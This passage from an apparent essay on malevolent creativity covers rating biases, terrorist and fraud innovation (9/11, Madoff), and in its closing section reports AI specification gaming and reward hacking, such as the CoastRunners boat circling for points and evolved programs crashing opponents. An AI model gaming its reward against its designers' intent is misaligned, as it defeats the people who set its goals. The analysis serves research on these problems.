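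Rating ideas for harm instead of usefulness may also distort the ratings of originality. In the 2020 study, participants whose ideas were rated more malevolent also tended to have ideas rated more original, with a correlation of 0.62. Harmful ideas may really be rarer, but the same four people gave both ratings, and their reaction to the harm may have affected how original they found the ideas.

Raters could also judge how likely each plan is to succeed. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues recommend asking participants to judge this too, and expect their answers to differ from the ratings of harm. Someone might consider burning down a neighbour's flat the most harmful revenge but think spreading a rumour about him is more likely to succeed.

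### Imagining revenge and taking it

All these tests measure what people can think of when asked. Revenge fantasies are common, and Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues note that actual retaliation is much rarer. A participant may write down cruel ideas to cooperate, because it is fun to think safely about forbidden things, or because she has read a lot of crime novels. Across studies, test scores correlated only between 0.14 and 0.36 with people's reports of their own habits, and those reports may also be inaccurate.

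Most of the participants were also students, and many of the samples were mostly women. *The Influence of Adverse Childhood Experiences on Malevolent Creativity in Young Adulthood*, for example, drew on 524 college students, 78 per cent of them women. Being cheated by a neighbour or kept awake by a roommate is a realistic provocation for students, but we can learn little from their responses about how a middle-aged accountant, who has access to things that students don't, would respond to losing a promotion.

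An employer who used a malevolent creativity test to screen out saboteurs would probably reject some novelists and former prison officers, who may think of harmful ideas without intending harm. She would probably also hire applicants with a grudge who gave only harmless answers.

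## How moral disapproval changes ratings of creativity

In the revenge tests at Graz, raters tended to find ideas more original when they also found them more malevolent. One might have expected the opposite, since people have a motive to give too little credit to ideas they disapprove of. Anyone who relies on a panel's ratings needs to know how disapproval affects them, because a low creativity score for a swindle could mean that the swindle is unoriginal or only that the panel finds it contemptible.

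### Creativity and degrees of wrongdoing

In *Layperson perceptions of malevolent creativity*, Chiera, Kaufman, Cropley and colleagues (2014) gave 626 laypeople four hypothetical situations with a total of 43 possible actions that varied in creativity and malevolence. The actions fell into five groups based on participants' ratings of malevolence: killing that people regard as moral, legal actions, immoral or unethical actions, nonviolent crimes and violent crimes.

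Creativity ratings did not fall steadily as the actions got worse, so disapproval does not simply lower them. Participants saw morally complex or ambiguous actions as more creative, and according to the 2025 review by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, they also rated violent crimes as more creative than nonviolent ones.

The ratings of the 43 actions are good evidence that people will call a wicked act creative, but poor evidence of how wickedness affects the ratings, because the actions differed in novelty as well as malevolence. Ambiguous actions may take more thought to devise. For example, someone who wants revenge on a dishonest boss can easily think of having a friendly talk or throwing a brick through the window, but has to work harder to think of something in between. To isolate the effect of disapproval, a researcher has to keep the invention the same and vary only how moral it is.

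### What each explanation predicts

Suppose raters judge the creativity of a new tool that opens car doors without a key. Half read that a locksmith made it to free children trapped in hot cars, and half read that a thief made it to steal cars. If the thief's tool gets a lower score, there are at least three possible reasons.

Raters may count moral worth as part of a creative thing's value. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) lists harmony among people, social approval, rarity and feasibility as standards for evaluating creativity, and a thief's tool does badly on the first two. Or raters' dislike of the thief may affect everything they are asked about him. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920 as the tendency to let a general feeling about a person colour ratings of particular qualities. Or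 raters may think of the tool's use to society and mark it down only for usefulness, which may lower its creativity score because usefulness is part of creativity.

A researcher could test these explanations against each other by asking for several ratings, telling some raters to judge usefulness from the thief's point of view, and adding a version in which the kindly locksmith has an unrelated misdeed in his past.

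| Explanation | Originality of the thief's tool | Creativity, when raters judge usefulness to the thief | Effect of the locksmith's unrelated misdeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality counts as part of value | Unchanged | Still lower | None |
| Dislike spreads to every rating | Lower | Still lower | Lowers every rating |
| Only usefulness falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |

More than one of them could be true at once. The existing experiments test parts of this design, mostly the last column.

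### Paintings by bad people

If learning about a painter's crimes changes how people rate the same painting, their dislike of the painter has probably spread to the work. Chituc (2020) recruited 235 people online, kept 159 after exclusions, and showed them art with a biography that made the artist a villain, a victim or neither. People liked the villain's art less and rated it lower in quality and interestingness. These differences were statistically reliable (p below 0.005), but the p-value doesn't measure their size. The victim's art scored as well as the neutral artist's, so a grim life story alone doesn't explain the villain's lower ratings.

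*Art Perception is Affected by Negative Knowledge about Famous and Unknown Artists* (2024) offers similar evidence. In the first of its two preregistered experiments, participants liked paintings less and judged them to be of lower quality when they believed the artist had behaved badly. They also found these paintings more arousing, so they had not simply lost interest.

*Two sides of the same mind*, a dissertation, reports experiments in which people liked both artworks and useful objects less if a person of bad character had made or merely owned them. For artworks, a bad maker reduced liking no more than a bad owner did, even though owning a thing contributes nothing to its design. Lee and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect outside art, using descriptions of fictitious people who were highly successful in various fields. If the description included something immoral, participants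 rated the person lower on competence, accomplishment and contribution, whatever the field.

None of these ratings measures creativity itself, however. Interestingness comes closest to originality, and quality is closer to value. Other findings make it doubtful that creativity ratings follow liking so closely. *In control but uninspired* (Kokkoris and Stavrova, 2024) reports a pilot and five preregistered experiments, with 1,644 participants in all, which found that people see artists with high self-control as less creative. People value self-control in colleagues, so a simple halo effect should have raised the ratings. Participants seem instead to have assumed that careful artists rely less on feeling and immediate experience.

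Katz, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit impressions of creative people*, found in four studies that a short story about a creative person leaves an automatic impression of creativity that is distinct from a generally good impression. Even the inventor of a new sex toy left an impression of creativity. But inventing sex toys is embarrassing rather than wrong, and people may judge the inventor more generously than they would a thief.

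Disapproval can also affect what people want done with a work more than how they see it. *Sexual assault accusations trigger stronger calls for artistic censorship than murder* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on research in which people were more willing to censor an artist's work or cut its price after an accusation of sexual assault than after several other accusations, although they didn't like the work any less. This comparison is between crimes, so it doesn't show whether an accusation of any kind lowers liking.

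A rater's mood also affects ratings of creativity, even when it has nothing to do with the idea or its author. Mastria, Agnoli and Corazza (2019) used pictures to influence people's emotions, then asked them to rate other people's suggested uses for everyday objects. Ratings of creativity were higher after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant or neutral ones. This makes a halo effect more plausible, but it doesn't clearly show that bad feeling lowers ratings. That would require lower ratings after unpleasant pictures than after neutral ones, and the main difference was between pleasant pictures and the other two kinds.

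### When cleverness softens the judgment

The creativity of an act can also affect how people judge it morally. Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino (2017), in *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion*, asked 247 law students about Pat, a cashier who steals $50 from a large shop. Half read that Pat took a $50 bill from the till, and the others read that Pat processed a fake return and kept the money.

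| Rating from 1 to 7 | Takes the bill | Fakes a return | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.39 | 3.27 | 0.63 |
| Unethicality | 6.71 | 6.42 | 0.35 |
| Deserved punishment | 5.65 | 5.01 | 0.52 |

The students judged both thefts very wrong and neither very creative. They still rated one more creative than the other, so disapproval doesn't erase every other distinction. The leniency toward the fake return is surprising because that theft takes more planning and adds a false record. Wiltermuth and colleagues had considered that creativity might make an offender look more determined and so more blameworthy. Across six studies, they found the leniency mainly when the offence seemed to do little harm, so it may not extend to an invention like a bomb.

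It would be unwise to rely much on the 2017 paper until somebody repeats its studies. In *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (2023), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson presented evidence of fraud in another paper by Gino and Wiltermuth. The post is part of a series on four papers that Gino co-authored. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors had helped to collect the data for the studies in the series. Gino has denied committing fraud. The 2017 paper isn't one of the four, but it has a page on Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators record who gathered the data for their joint work.

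A pilot study in the 2025 review by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues gives some independent support. They wrote 46 pairs of aggressive acts, each with an ordinary and a creative version. In one pair, the ordinary version has somebody steal a roommate's diary and use its secrets for blackmail, while in the creative version they get the secrets through a chatbot that poses as a therapist. Twenty-one people rated all 92 acts. They judged the creative versions far more creative (by 2.83 standard deviations), far funnier (1.79), and about equally harmful, physically and mentally. Yet they thought the short-term consequences of the creative versions were less severe (0.55) and endorsed those acts more (0.56), which the review calls a benevolence bias. The sample is very small, and the versions differ in more than creativity, since some people may find the chatbot less intrusive than the theft of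 a diary.

### Which explanation the data favour

The halo explanation has the most evidence, but only for ratings of liking, quality and competence. Nobody in these experiments rated an invention as less original because its maker was wicked, and the study of 43 actions is evidence against a consistent penalty for wickedness.

If moral disapproval lowered only an invention's perceived usefulness, it would have little effect on ratings of creativity, because usefulness seems to count for little in them. Weisberg and colleagues found the role of value doubtful in their scenario studies. In *The Construct Validity of Creativity*, Pichot, Bonetto and colleagues (2022) examined earlier studies and concluded that novelty and value are largely independent and that novelty explains most of the variation in judgments of creativity. A panel that thinks the thief's tool useless might therefore still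 give it a high score for creativity.

Those weights aren't fixed, though. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya had 121 people rate ideas and studied how the weights of novelty and usefulness change with the idea's relevance to the real world and the rater's personality. If the weights differ between raters, two people who agree that the tool is original and useless can disagree about how creative it is.

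A later study by an overlapping team, *Aiming at Creativity and Ending up with a Range from Low-Hanging Fruits* (Pichot, Forthmann and colleagues, 2024), complicates matters further. The researchers looked for a single quantity underlying ratings of novelty and value, as one would expect from the standard definition of creativity. The quantity they found rose with value and fell with novelty. It ranged from useful but obvious ideas to novel but foolish ones, so it isn't a scale of creativity in the usual sense.

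The explanation that morality is part of value has been tested least directly. Testing it requires ratings of originality, effectiveness for the maker and overall creativity for one invention under two moral descriptions, and none of these experiments reports all three ratings. Japp (2025), in *Exploring Evaluations of Aggression Within Malevolent Creativity*, notes that little research examines how people judge the originality and harmfulness of aggressive ideas. Japp's dissertation asked for the two ratings separately and found that they depended partly on the rater's personality. For now, the best guess is that disapproval lowers how much people like something and how good they think it is more than how new they find it.

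### How an average hides the disagreement

Suppose a swindler bolts a convincing fake deposit box to a bank's wall, next to the real one where shopkeepers leave their takings at night, and tapes an "out of order" notice over the real slot. Five raters read the plan and score its creativity from 1 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Rater | Originality | Usefulness | Creativity (average of the two) | Effectiveness for the swindler | Harm to others |
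|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Average | 8.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

A researcher who publishes only the average score of 5.2 will leave readers thinking that the plan is middling, which no rater thought. A cash bag with a slightly better zip, rated 5 for originality and 5.4 for usefulness, would get the same score.

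Researchers often multiply the scores instead of averaging them. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), five trained judges rated ideas for novelty and usefulness out of ten, and the researchers multiplied the two after adjusting the scores within each task. Multiplying each rater's raw scores here gives the swindle an average of 15.6 and the cash bag about 27, so they no longer tie. But an ordinary padlock with the swindle's scores reversed, high for usefulness and low for originality, would also get 15.6.

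The two columns on the right show a disagreement that even separate scales for originality and usefulness miss. A and D both gave the plan 2 for usefulness, but A thinks it would work and objects to the theft, while D thinks the shopkeepers would notice the new box. They disagree about whether the swindler had a good idea, but gave the same score because "useful" is broad enough to cover both objections.

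### Collecting the ratings

A panel should therefore rate novelty, effectiveness for the maker and harm on separate scales, and researchers should report the three ratings separately. A researcher who also wants a creativity rating should ask the panel for one directly instead of calculating it from the other three. She can then see whether the creativity rating drops as harm increases while novelty and effectiveness stay the same, a comparison the existing research lacks.

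Separate scales don't prevent a halo effect if the same person fills them all in at one sitting. It is safer to have one group rate novelty and effectiveness and another rate harm. The first group needs to know what the invention is for, but not who invented it or what else that person did. The second group could read a plain account of what happened to the victims, without the ingenious details, in case cleverness makes them lenient.

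The wording of the descriptions can also affect a panel's ratings. In the multi-agent study, a language model rewrote every idea in about 100 words in the same plain style, and the judges saw human and machine ideas mixed in random order. A researcher comparing crimes with harmless inventions could do the same, but would need to check that the rewriting kept what made each idea new.

When a panel has to choose a single winner, somebody must decide how much each scale counts. Publishing that decision is better than leaving each rater to make it privately.

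### Praise or bias

Participants in the 2014 study still applied the word "creative" to violent crimes, so these findings don't settle whether the word carries praise. If they had withheld it from things they thought wrong, that would have fit the view that praise is part of its meaning, as does the unease many people feel about calling a terrorist attack creative.

When people rate a work lower because its maker is immoral, the effect looks more like bias than part of what "creative" means. If the maker's morality were part of the meaning, people should be willing to give it as a reason for their ratings. But almost nobody who marks down a villain's painting would say that good brushwork requires a clean record, and competent speakers should be willing to correct a judgment they can't defend.

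Even a clear drop in creativity ratings for immoral inventions wouldn't confirm the thick-concept account, because Sánchez-Dorado says that calling something creative praises its novelty, not its morality. A test of her view would vary the value of the novelty and hold morality constant. Tesla's thought camera would be a good item for this, since researchers could tell half the participants that the retina doesn't work as Tesla supposed and see whether they still call the idea creative.

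## Judging terrorist and criminal innovation

A panel can rate a hypothetical swindle if somebody estimates how well it would work. But the success of a real attack or fraud depends partly on people who try to stop it and learn from each attempt. This is awkward for the functional model, under which a novel product is creative if it achieves its maker's purpose.

### Four criteria and the attacks of 9/11

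*Malevolent Innovation* (Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley, 2012) judged the attacks of 11 September 2001 by four criteria for functional products. A product is novel if it is new in its setting, relevant and effective (a single criterion) if it fits the problem and solves it, elegant if its parts fit together neatly, and generalizable if people can use it for other problems. Novelty and effectiveness are the basic criteria, and the other two add to a product's creativity. The paper clip met all four when it was new, since one bent wire held papers together without piercing them and could hold many other things. The psychologists concluded that creativity had helped the attackers achieve their goals.

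The 9/11 attacks score high on novelty, though less for the basic idea than for how al-Qaeda developed it. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010), a report on a workshop of terrorism researchers, describes 9/11 as a merger of two older methods, hijacking and suicide bombing. The merger itself had a precursor in 1974, when Samuel Byck, an unemployed salesman, tried to hijack an airliner at Baltimore and crash it into the White House, but the plane never left the gate. In *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, Moghadam claims only that 9/11 was the first successful operation to crash several hijacked aircraft into targets on the ground.

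Effectiveness depends on which purpose the judge picks. In the September 11 attacks, three of the four planes hit their targets and nearly 3,000 people were killed, so the plan worked as a means of killing and of getting attention. But Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, had gone ahead despite objections from his Taliban hosts, and they lost power in Afghanistan within three months.

The plan had some elegance in the technical sense, though the word is uncomfortable here. Dolnik (2006), in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, observes that it combined the advantages of several terrorist tactics in a single event. Generalizability is harder to judge, because the method stopped working almost at once.

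### When the other side finds out

The September 11 attacks depended on passengers expecting an ordinary hijacking, in which it was sensible to cooperate because hijackers usually wanted live hostages to bargain with. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 stopped expecting one within about seventy minutes of the first crash. Their plane left Newark at 8:42, four minutes before the first plane hit the World Trade Center, and hijackers took it over at about 9:28. Passengers who phoned their families learned what had happened in New York. At 9:57 the passengers fought back, and the hijackers crashed the plane into a field in Pennsylvania, well short of Washington.

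*Malevolent Innovation* calls this loss of effect "decay" and holds that every creative product begins to undermine itself once people use it. Ordinary inventions also lose their value, but usually because a better one comes along. The Britannia Bridge carried its hundredth train as well as its first because using it did not prompt countermeasures. Terrorism is different because, as Hari (2012) explains in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Counterterrorism*, an attack has to surprise its targets or they will take precautions. Novelty therefore helps make an attack effective, so the functional model's two basic criteria are not independent.

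A judge who goes by results would count Flight 93 as a foiled plot, even though it followed the same plan as the other three hijackings. The judge would then have to call the same plan creative in three cases and not in the fourth. Specifying whom the method would work against avoids this inconsistency. It was very effective against passengers who had never heard of it, but it failed on Flight 93, where passengers had.

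*Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* (Logan, Ligon and Derrick, 2019) looked for the dimensions of innovation in data on a large sample of attacks. It found novelty, relevance and elegance, but not generalizability. Perhaps the record of a single attack contains too little information to judge whether the method would work elsewhere. Another possible reason is decay, because defenders study hardest the attacks that would be most useful to copy.

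#### Surprise without novelty

An attack can surprise people without being new. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, the political scientist Martha Crenshaw described groups that call on followers anywhere to use whatever means they have, such as driving into a crowd. Nobody, including the group itself, knows who will act, or when and where. The timing and place may surprise the police even though the method is old.

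Crenshaw said the same of several of the worst recent attacks. On 7 October 2023, Hamas exploited weaknesses on the Israeli side and was willing to commit atrocities and accept the outrage that followed, but its methods were not extremely sophisticated. A judge who assumes that such a shocking attack must have used an original method will overrate its creativity.

#### Whether blocked attackers switch methods

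Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley describe terrorists and those who fight them as producing "competing solutions", so that each side's success becomes the other side's problem. In Dolnik's example, the Provisional IRA and British specialists took turns defeating each other's bomb technology for about 25 years.

Aircraft hijacking is the most studied contest of this kind. Hijackers made 82 attempts worldwide in 1969, 37 of them in the United States. American airports began screening passengers and luggage under measures adopted in 1972, and US attempts fell from 31 to three within a year. Some researchers think that terrorists then turned from hijacking airliners to bombing them, which Crenshaw calls the substitution effect. Bombs on airliners killed 286 people in nine attacks in the 1960s, and 1,144 people in twelve attacks in the 1980s.

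Dolnik doubts that screening made hijackers switch to bombing. Many of the hijackers it stopped were homesick Cubans and others who only wanted to get somewhere, so they had no reason to bomb a plane. The figures are also weaker evidence of substitution than they seem. There were only three more attacks in the 1980s, and two of them, against Air India in 1985 and Pan Am in 1988, account for about half of the deaths, so the increase was mostly in the number of people each bomb killed.

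### How often terrorists do anything new

*Violent Extremist Innovation* (2021), from ICSR, a London research centre on radicalisation, says that terrorists innovate constantly to get round the state. Other specialists have said nearly the opposite. Crenshaw, in a paper for the 2010 workshop, quotes Dolnik's judgement that in fifty years of terrorist operations "very few incidents strike the observer as creative in any way". She also cites Ariel Merari, who thought in 1999 that terrorism had hardly changed in a century, and Bruce Hoffman, who described terrorists as politically radical but conservative in their operations.

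Much of this disagreement comes from how innovation is defined. Dolnik counts both introducing a new method and improving an existing one, so a group that gets slightly better at what it already does is innovating, and most groups that survive will qualify. If innovation has to be new to the world, almost nothing qualifies. *Terrorist Innovation* (2016) uses the same broad definition as Dolnik and concludes that terrorists' innovation is evolutionary, not revolutionary, because the technology they use is never completely new.

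Crenshaw distinguishes new tactics from new strategies. A strategic innovation needs both a new goal and a new way of connecting operations to it, as when Palestinian groups began hijacking the airliners of Israel's allies to bring outside powers into the conflict. She expects such changes to be rare and doesn't assume that they succeed, so by her definition a group can innovate and still fail.

The strongest evidence against frequent innovation is that terrorists keep choosing the same few methods. Dolnik found that the proportions of the different tactics had stayed fairly constant for forty years. Some of the more sophisticated groups had even moved towards suicide bombing, a cruder method than the available technology allowed. The editor's introduction to Moghadam's essay suggests that groups are afraid of failing with something untried. Defences then concentrate on the usual methods,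 so a group that does try something new may do exceptional damage. A list of famous attacks therefore gives a misleading idea of how inventive terrorists are.

### Pressure, leaders and the shape of the group

Gill, Horgan and colleagues (2013), in *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations*, note that researchers have modelled in some detail how terrorist groups imitate one another, but have paid much less attention to how groups come up with something new. The paper takes a framework from the psychology of ordinary workplaces and illustrates it with cases from the history of terrorism. *Violent Innovation*, a handbook chapter, explains that this borrowing makes sense because violent groups must keep finding new and secret ways to recruit, raise money and plan, and other organisations face the same general sort of problem.

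The researchers at the 2010 workshop agreed that terrorists usually innovate to get round an obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, began working towards chemical attacks after its leader failed in elections. Al-Qaeda turned to recruits living in Britain when tighter security after 2001 kept it from sending its own people. But the organisers had deliberately chosen seven cases in which terrorists innovated. Nearly every terrorist group faces obstacles, so these cases can't show why only a minority respond with new ideas.

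Dolnik's design is better for that question, because he compared four groups that differed in how innovative they were and considered ten possible explanations. He found that groups under pressure often attack other targets or attack harder instead of innovating. A less rational factor, fascination with a particular weapon or technology or with innovation itself, best distinguished the innovators. With ten explanations and only four groups, though, several quite different theories could fit the results equally well.

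Larger samples suggest that pressure has mixed effects. In *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks*, Logan, Damadzic and colleagues used a large set of attacks that researchers had coded for creativity. Their results suggest that constraints inside a group motivate novel tactics, but that both internal and external constraints can make attacks fail. In terms of the functional model, pressure can make an attack more novel but less effective, so it may not make the attack more creative overall.

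#### Who had the idea

Workshop participants also agreed that leaders matter, but not on what kind of leader helps innovation. Moghadam's study of 9/11 shows why that question is difficult. Khaled Sheikh Muhammad, who conceived the operation, did not formally belong to al-Qaeda when he proposed it. He and his nephew had spent years on earlier plans to attack airliners. Bin Laden approved the operation, paid for it and chose some of the team, then left the execution to skilled subordinates. Moghadam concludes that the plot needed initiative from below as well as decisions from above, and that al-Qaeda was unusual among terrorist groups in its willingness to hear proposals from outsiders.

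Anyone judging who was creative therefore has to divide the credit. Muhammad had the idea. Bin Laden recognised its possibilities and, according to Moghadam, made a grandiose vision feasible, which takes judgment but perhaps not much imagination.

Experience doesn't necessarily make leaders more daring. In *Older and Wiser*, Logan, Crayne and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that groups with more experienced leaders aimed a larger share of their attacks at soft targets, which have little protection. Groups still led by their founders attacked well-protected targets less often than other groups did. These findings concern targets, not new methods, but they fit the idea that long-serving terrorist leaders prefer what is likely to work.

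Researchers also disagree about how much territory matters to innovation. ICSR found that jihadists innovated more than far-right extremists, mostly because they could train and experiment in places that no government controlled. The workshop gave little weight to safe havens. The two findings are compatible if a haven helps a group innovate but is not necessary, as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 suggests. Most of this research concerns groups, but GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that attackers increasingly act alone.

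### Madoff and the age of the trick

Most crime is no more original than most terrorism. Cropley and Cropley begin with a Canadian teenager who wanted to see a film but had no money. He took a new television from a parked truck, sold it in a bar for $20, the price of a ticket and popcorn, and went to the film. The police arrested him that evening. Cropley and Cropley contrast this with what they call creative or resourceful crime, in which offenders use cunning or develop new techniques. They think it is easiest to see in fraud.

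Fraud methods also stay effective longer than terrorist methods. Terrorists want everybody to know about their attacks and so reveal how they did them, while a fraud that nobody notices can go on working for years. Its long run can therefore be mistaken for a sign of ingenuity. By his own account, Bernie Madoff began his Ponzi scheme in the early 1990s, and investigators suspect that it started sooner. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

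Charles Ponzi had made such schemes famous in 1920 by promising investors 50 per cent in 45 days, and his own collapsed within the year. Madoff reported about 10 per cent a year, with hardly a losing month. Such a fraud can last much longer at the lower rate because the debt to investors grows more slowly. Someone who gave Ponzi $100 and kept reinvesting would have been owed about $2,560 after eight rounds, or just under a year, compared with about $110 from Madoff.

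That was a shrewd refinement, but promising less is not a very original idea, and much of the scheme's success had other causes. People trusted Madoff because he ran a respected trading firm and had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos started warning the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000 that the returns could not be genuine. The commission's inspector general later found that its staff had never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent party.

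On the functional model, Madoff's fraud was extremely effective for a long time but only slightly novel, so it was slightly creative at most. It lasted more because people failed to check it than because he was inventive. The "complexity" that amazed one of his victims may have been mostly paperwork.

Any swindle is the first of its kind if it is described narrowly enough. A judge could give Madoff's fraud a higher score by calling it the first of its size to pass for a dull, exclusive investment, but it is more useful to ask whether the new feature changed how the fraud worked. Madoff's modest returns did so to some extent, but the fraud's size did not.

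### From having an idea to acting on it

Madoff and the 9/11 plotters carried out their plans, which most people with harmful ideas never do. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues describe several stages between malevolent creativity and malevolent innovation. People define the problem, think of ideas, judge the ideas' value and likely consequences, choose one, and then act. Sometimes they also seek support from others.

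The reviewers cite an estimate that people never carry out 70 to 90 per cent of creative ideas. This figure is for creative ideas in general, and the share could easily be higher for harmful ones, since people who try to carry them out risk prison.

Their own unpublished results suggest as much. After two of the revenge tests, the researchers asked participants whether they would carry out their ideas in real life. Only 18.7 per cent of 107 people said yes in one study, and about 7 per cent of 79 in the other. In both, those who said no tended to score higher on the test. Perhaps people write more freely when they have no intention of acting, or perhaps people whose ideas were all mild, such as no longer greeting a neighbour, could truthfully say yes. Participants could only answer yes or no, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

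In another study, 160 people rated how likely various circumstances were to make them act, from 1 to 5. Harm to friends or family came first, at 4.11, followed by a wrongdoer who showed no remorse, at 3.71. A threat to their worldview came last, at 2.43. Terrorists often say they are acting because of such a threat, so these revenge tests are probably a better guide to feuds than to political violence.

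Feelings about the victim also matter. Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2022) found that thinking up a harmful idea made people feel better about carrying it out later only when they saw the target as more human-like. Revenge may be more satisfying against somebody who can understand it, even though people are often said to find it easier to hurt those they regard as less than human. However, wanting to act is only loosely connected with inventiveness. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues report three later studies by Nguyen's group, in which people devised ways to damage a rival university's image. The creativity of the ideas correlated between −0.10 and 0.29 with the wish to carry them out.

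Support from other people may matter more. One person can sabotage a colleague's files, but a plan that needs money and many helpers has to win support. Muhammad first described his plan to bin Laden in 1996 and did not get approval until about two years later. By then the plan had gained a sponsor but was hardly more original. The reviewers add that a harmful plan may not need active support if nobody objects to it.

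Gamman and Raein (2010), who study design and crime, observe that not all creative people can turn their ideas into innovations, "unlike the most skilled criminals". This is partly true by definition, since nobody would call a criminal highly skilled if he never carried out his schemes. Carrying out an idea also takes abilities that have little to do with creativity. Crenshaw points out that the 9/11 attackers had to live for a year in a strange country without giving the plot away. Their patience and secrecy made them more dangerous without making the plot more creative.

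### What defenders gain from the word, and what it costs

In *Recognise the creativity behind crime, then you can thwart it*, David Cropley argues for using creativity research against criminals. One benefit is that defenders learn to vary their own behaviour. Cropley and Cropley cite researchers who want auditors to be less predictable by changing the timing and type of their checks. They also describe how police in Boston, where witnesses were afraid to be seen talking to officers, set up a number for anonymous text messages and advertised it by giving away ice cream from a converted truck, after which the number of useful tips rose sharply.

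Creative defences can also be bad ideas. The same authors mention, without endorsing it, a proposal for airliners to drop dart pistols from the ceiling during a hijacking so that passengers would outgun the hijackers. This would be a poor idea if the hijackers reached the pistols first. Regulators didn't need creativity to catch Madoff, since one routine call to confirm his trades would probably have been enough.

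Decay suggests that quickly telling people what is happening can defeat an attack that works only because they misunderstand it, as phone calls did on Flight 93. Fraud warnings work on the same principle. Telling people helps much less against a gunman, whose victims usually understand the situation already.

Blocking familiar methods is also worthwhile, even if it pushes attackers towards new ones. The research on constraints found that pressure can produce failures as well as novelty. Most attackers use proven methods, so a defender who neglected those methods to imagine unusual plots would be preparing for the less common threat.

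Predicting the new plots is much harder. In five of the seven cases at the 2010 workshop, the researchers thought the police or intelligence services could have had some warning, but its significance was clear only in hindsight. They recommended taking failed attempts seriously, because groups learn from them. Muhammad's earlier plot against airliners failed in Manila in 1995. A defender who classed it as uncreative for that reason would have ignored the best available evidence of how he thought.

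The objection that "creative" flatters attackers has some merit. *Turning to the dark side* argues that research on organisations routinely presents creativity as good and necessary, so the word may imply approval even when the speaker intends none. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues worry that admiration for clever cruelty leads to lighter punishment and encourages imitators. However, their pilot study compared clever acts with ordinary ones and did not test whether calling the same act "creative" makes people more lenient. Terrorists want attention, so it would be reasonable to avoid the word in public until someone tests this.

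Contempt for terrorists can also do harm. Rasmussen and Hafez found that the authorities had often underestimated a group before its successful attack. An analyst can avoid both praising attackers and underestimating them by describing what was new about an attack and what it depended on. For example, the 9/11 hijackers relied on passengers expecting to be hostages. An airline can use that fact to decide what to change, and nobody would take it as a compliment to the hijackers.

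## Judging AI systems that reach a goal in a harmful or unwanted way

Madoff and the 9/11 hijackers knew what they wanted, so we can ask whether they got it. An AI system can reach a goal by harmful means that nobody asked for, which makes it harder to say whose goal it reached. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its written objective in a way its designers did not want, and reward hacking when this happens during reward-based training. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of programs that write code, defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal "at the expense of the designer's intent". Anyone who asks whether such a solution was effective has to choose between judging it by the reward signal and judging it by the designer's intent.

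### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

The standard example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes how it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Most people who play the game try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a player with a high score would also finish the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

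The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent was better than people at collecting points, because the people were presumably racing. The difference might take little skill. As an invented example, suppose each target is worth 10 points and a racing boat hits 30 of them in 90 seconds, scoring 300. If a lap of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and earns 30 points, a boat that stays there completes 12 laps in the same time and scores 360.

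DeepMind (2020) attributes the mistake to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, every position has a fixed value, and the reward for a move is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one. If the value is the number of metres of the course the boat has covered, going 50 metres forward earns 50 points and coming back loses 50. If we ignore the discount that researchers often apply to later rewards, a full circle earns nothing under this scheme, whereas in CoastRunners each circle earned the points for three targets.

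*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and several dozen colleagues, collects anecdotes from people who evolve programs by selecting the best and varying them. In the 1990s Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that reached high speed by falling over. In a five-in-a-row contest on an unlimited board, one evolved player won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.

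The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna started an early list of cases in which AI systems reached a goal in an unwanted way. Kotaku quotes her as restricting it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so a boat that ran aground because of poor steering would not qualify.

### New to the agent and new to the world

A human inventor's idea needs only to be new to her, which is why Debbie Brill's backward high jump was creative even though Fosbury had done it first. The boat-racing agent passes this test too easily. It began by acting more or less at random, so anything it learned would have been new to it, including how to finish the race in the ordinary way. Livingston adds that using a means must not depend on knowing that somebody else has used it, but an agent that learns only by trial and error always meets this condition.

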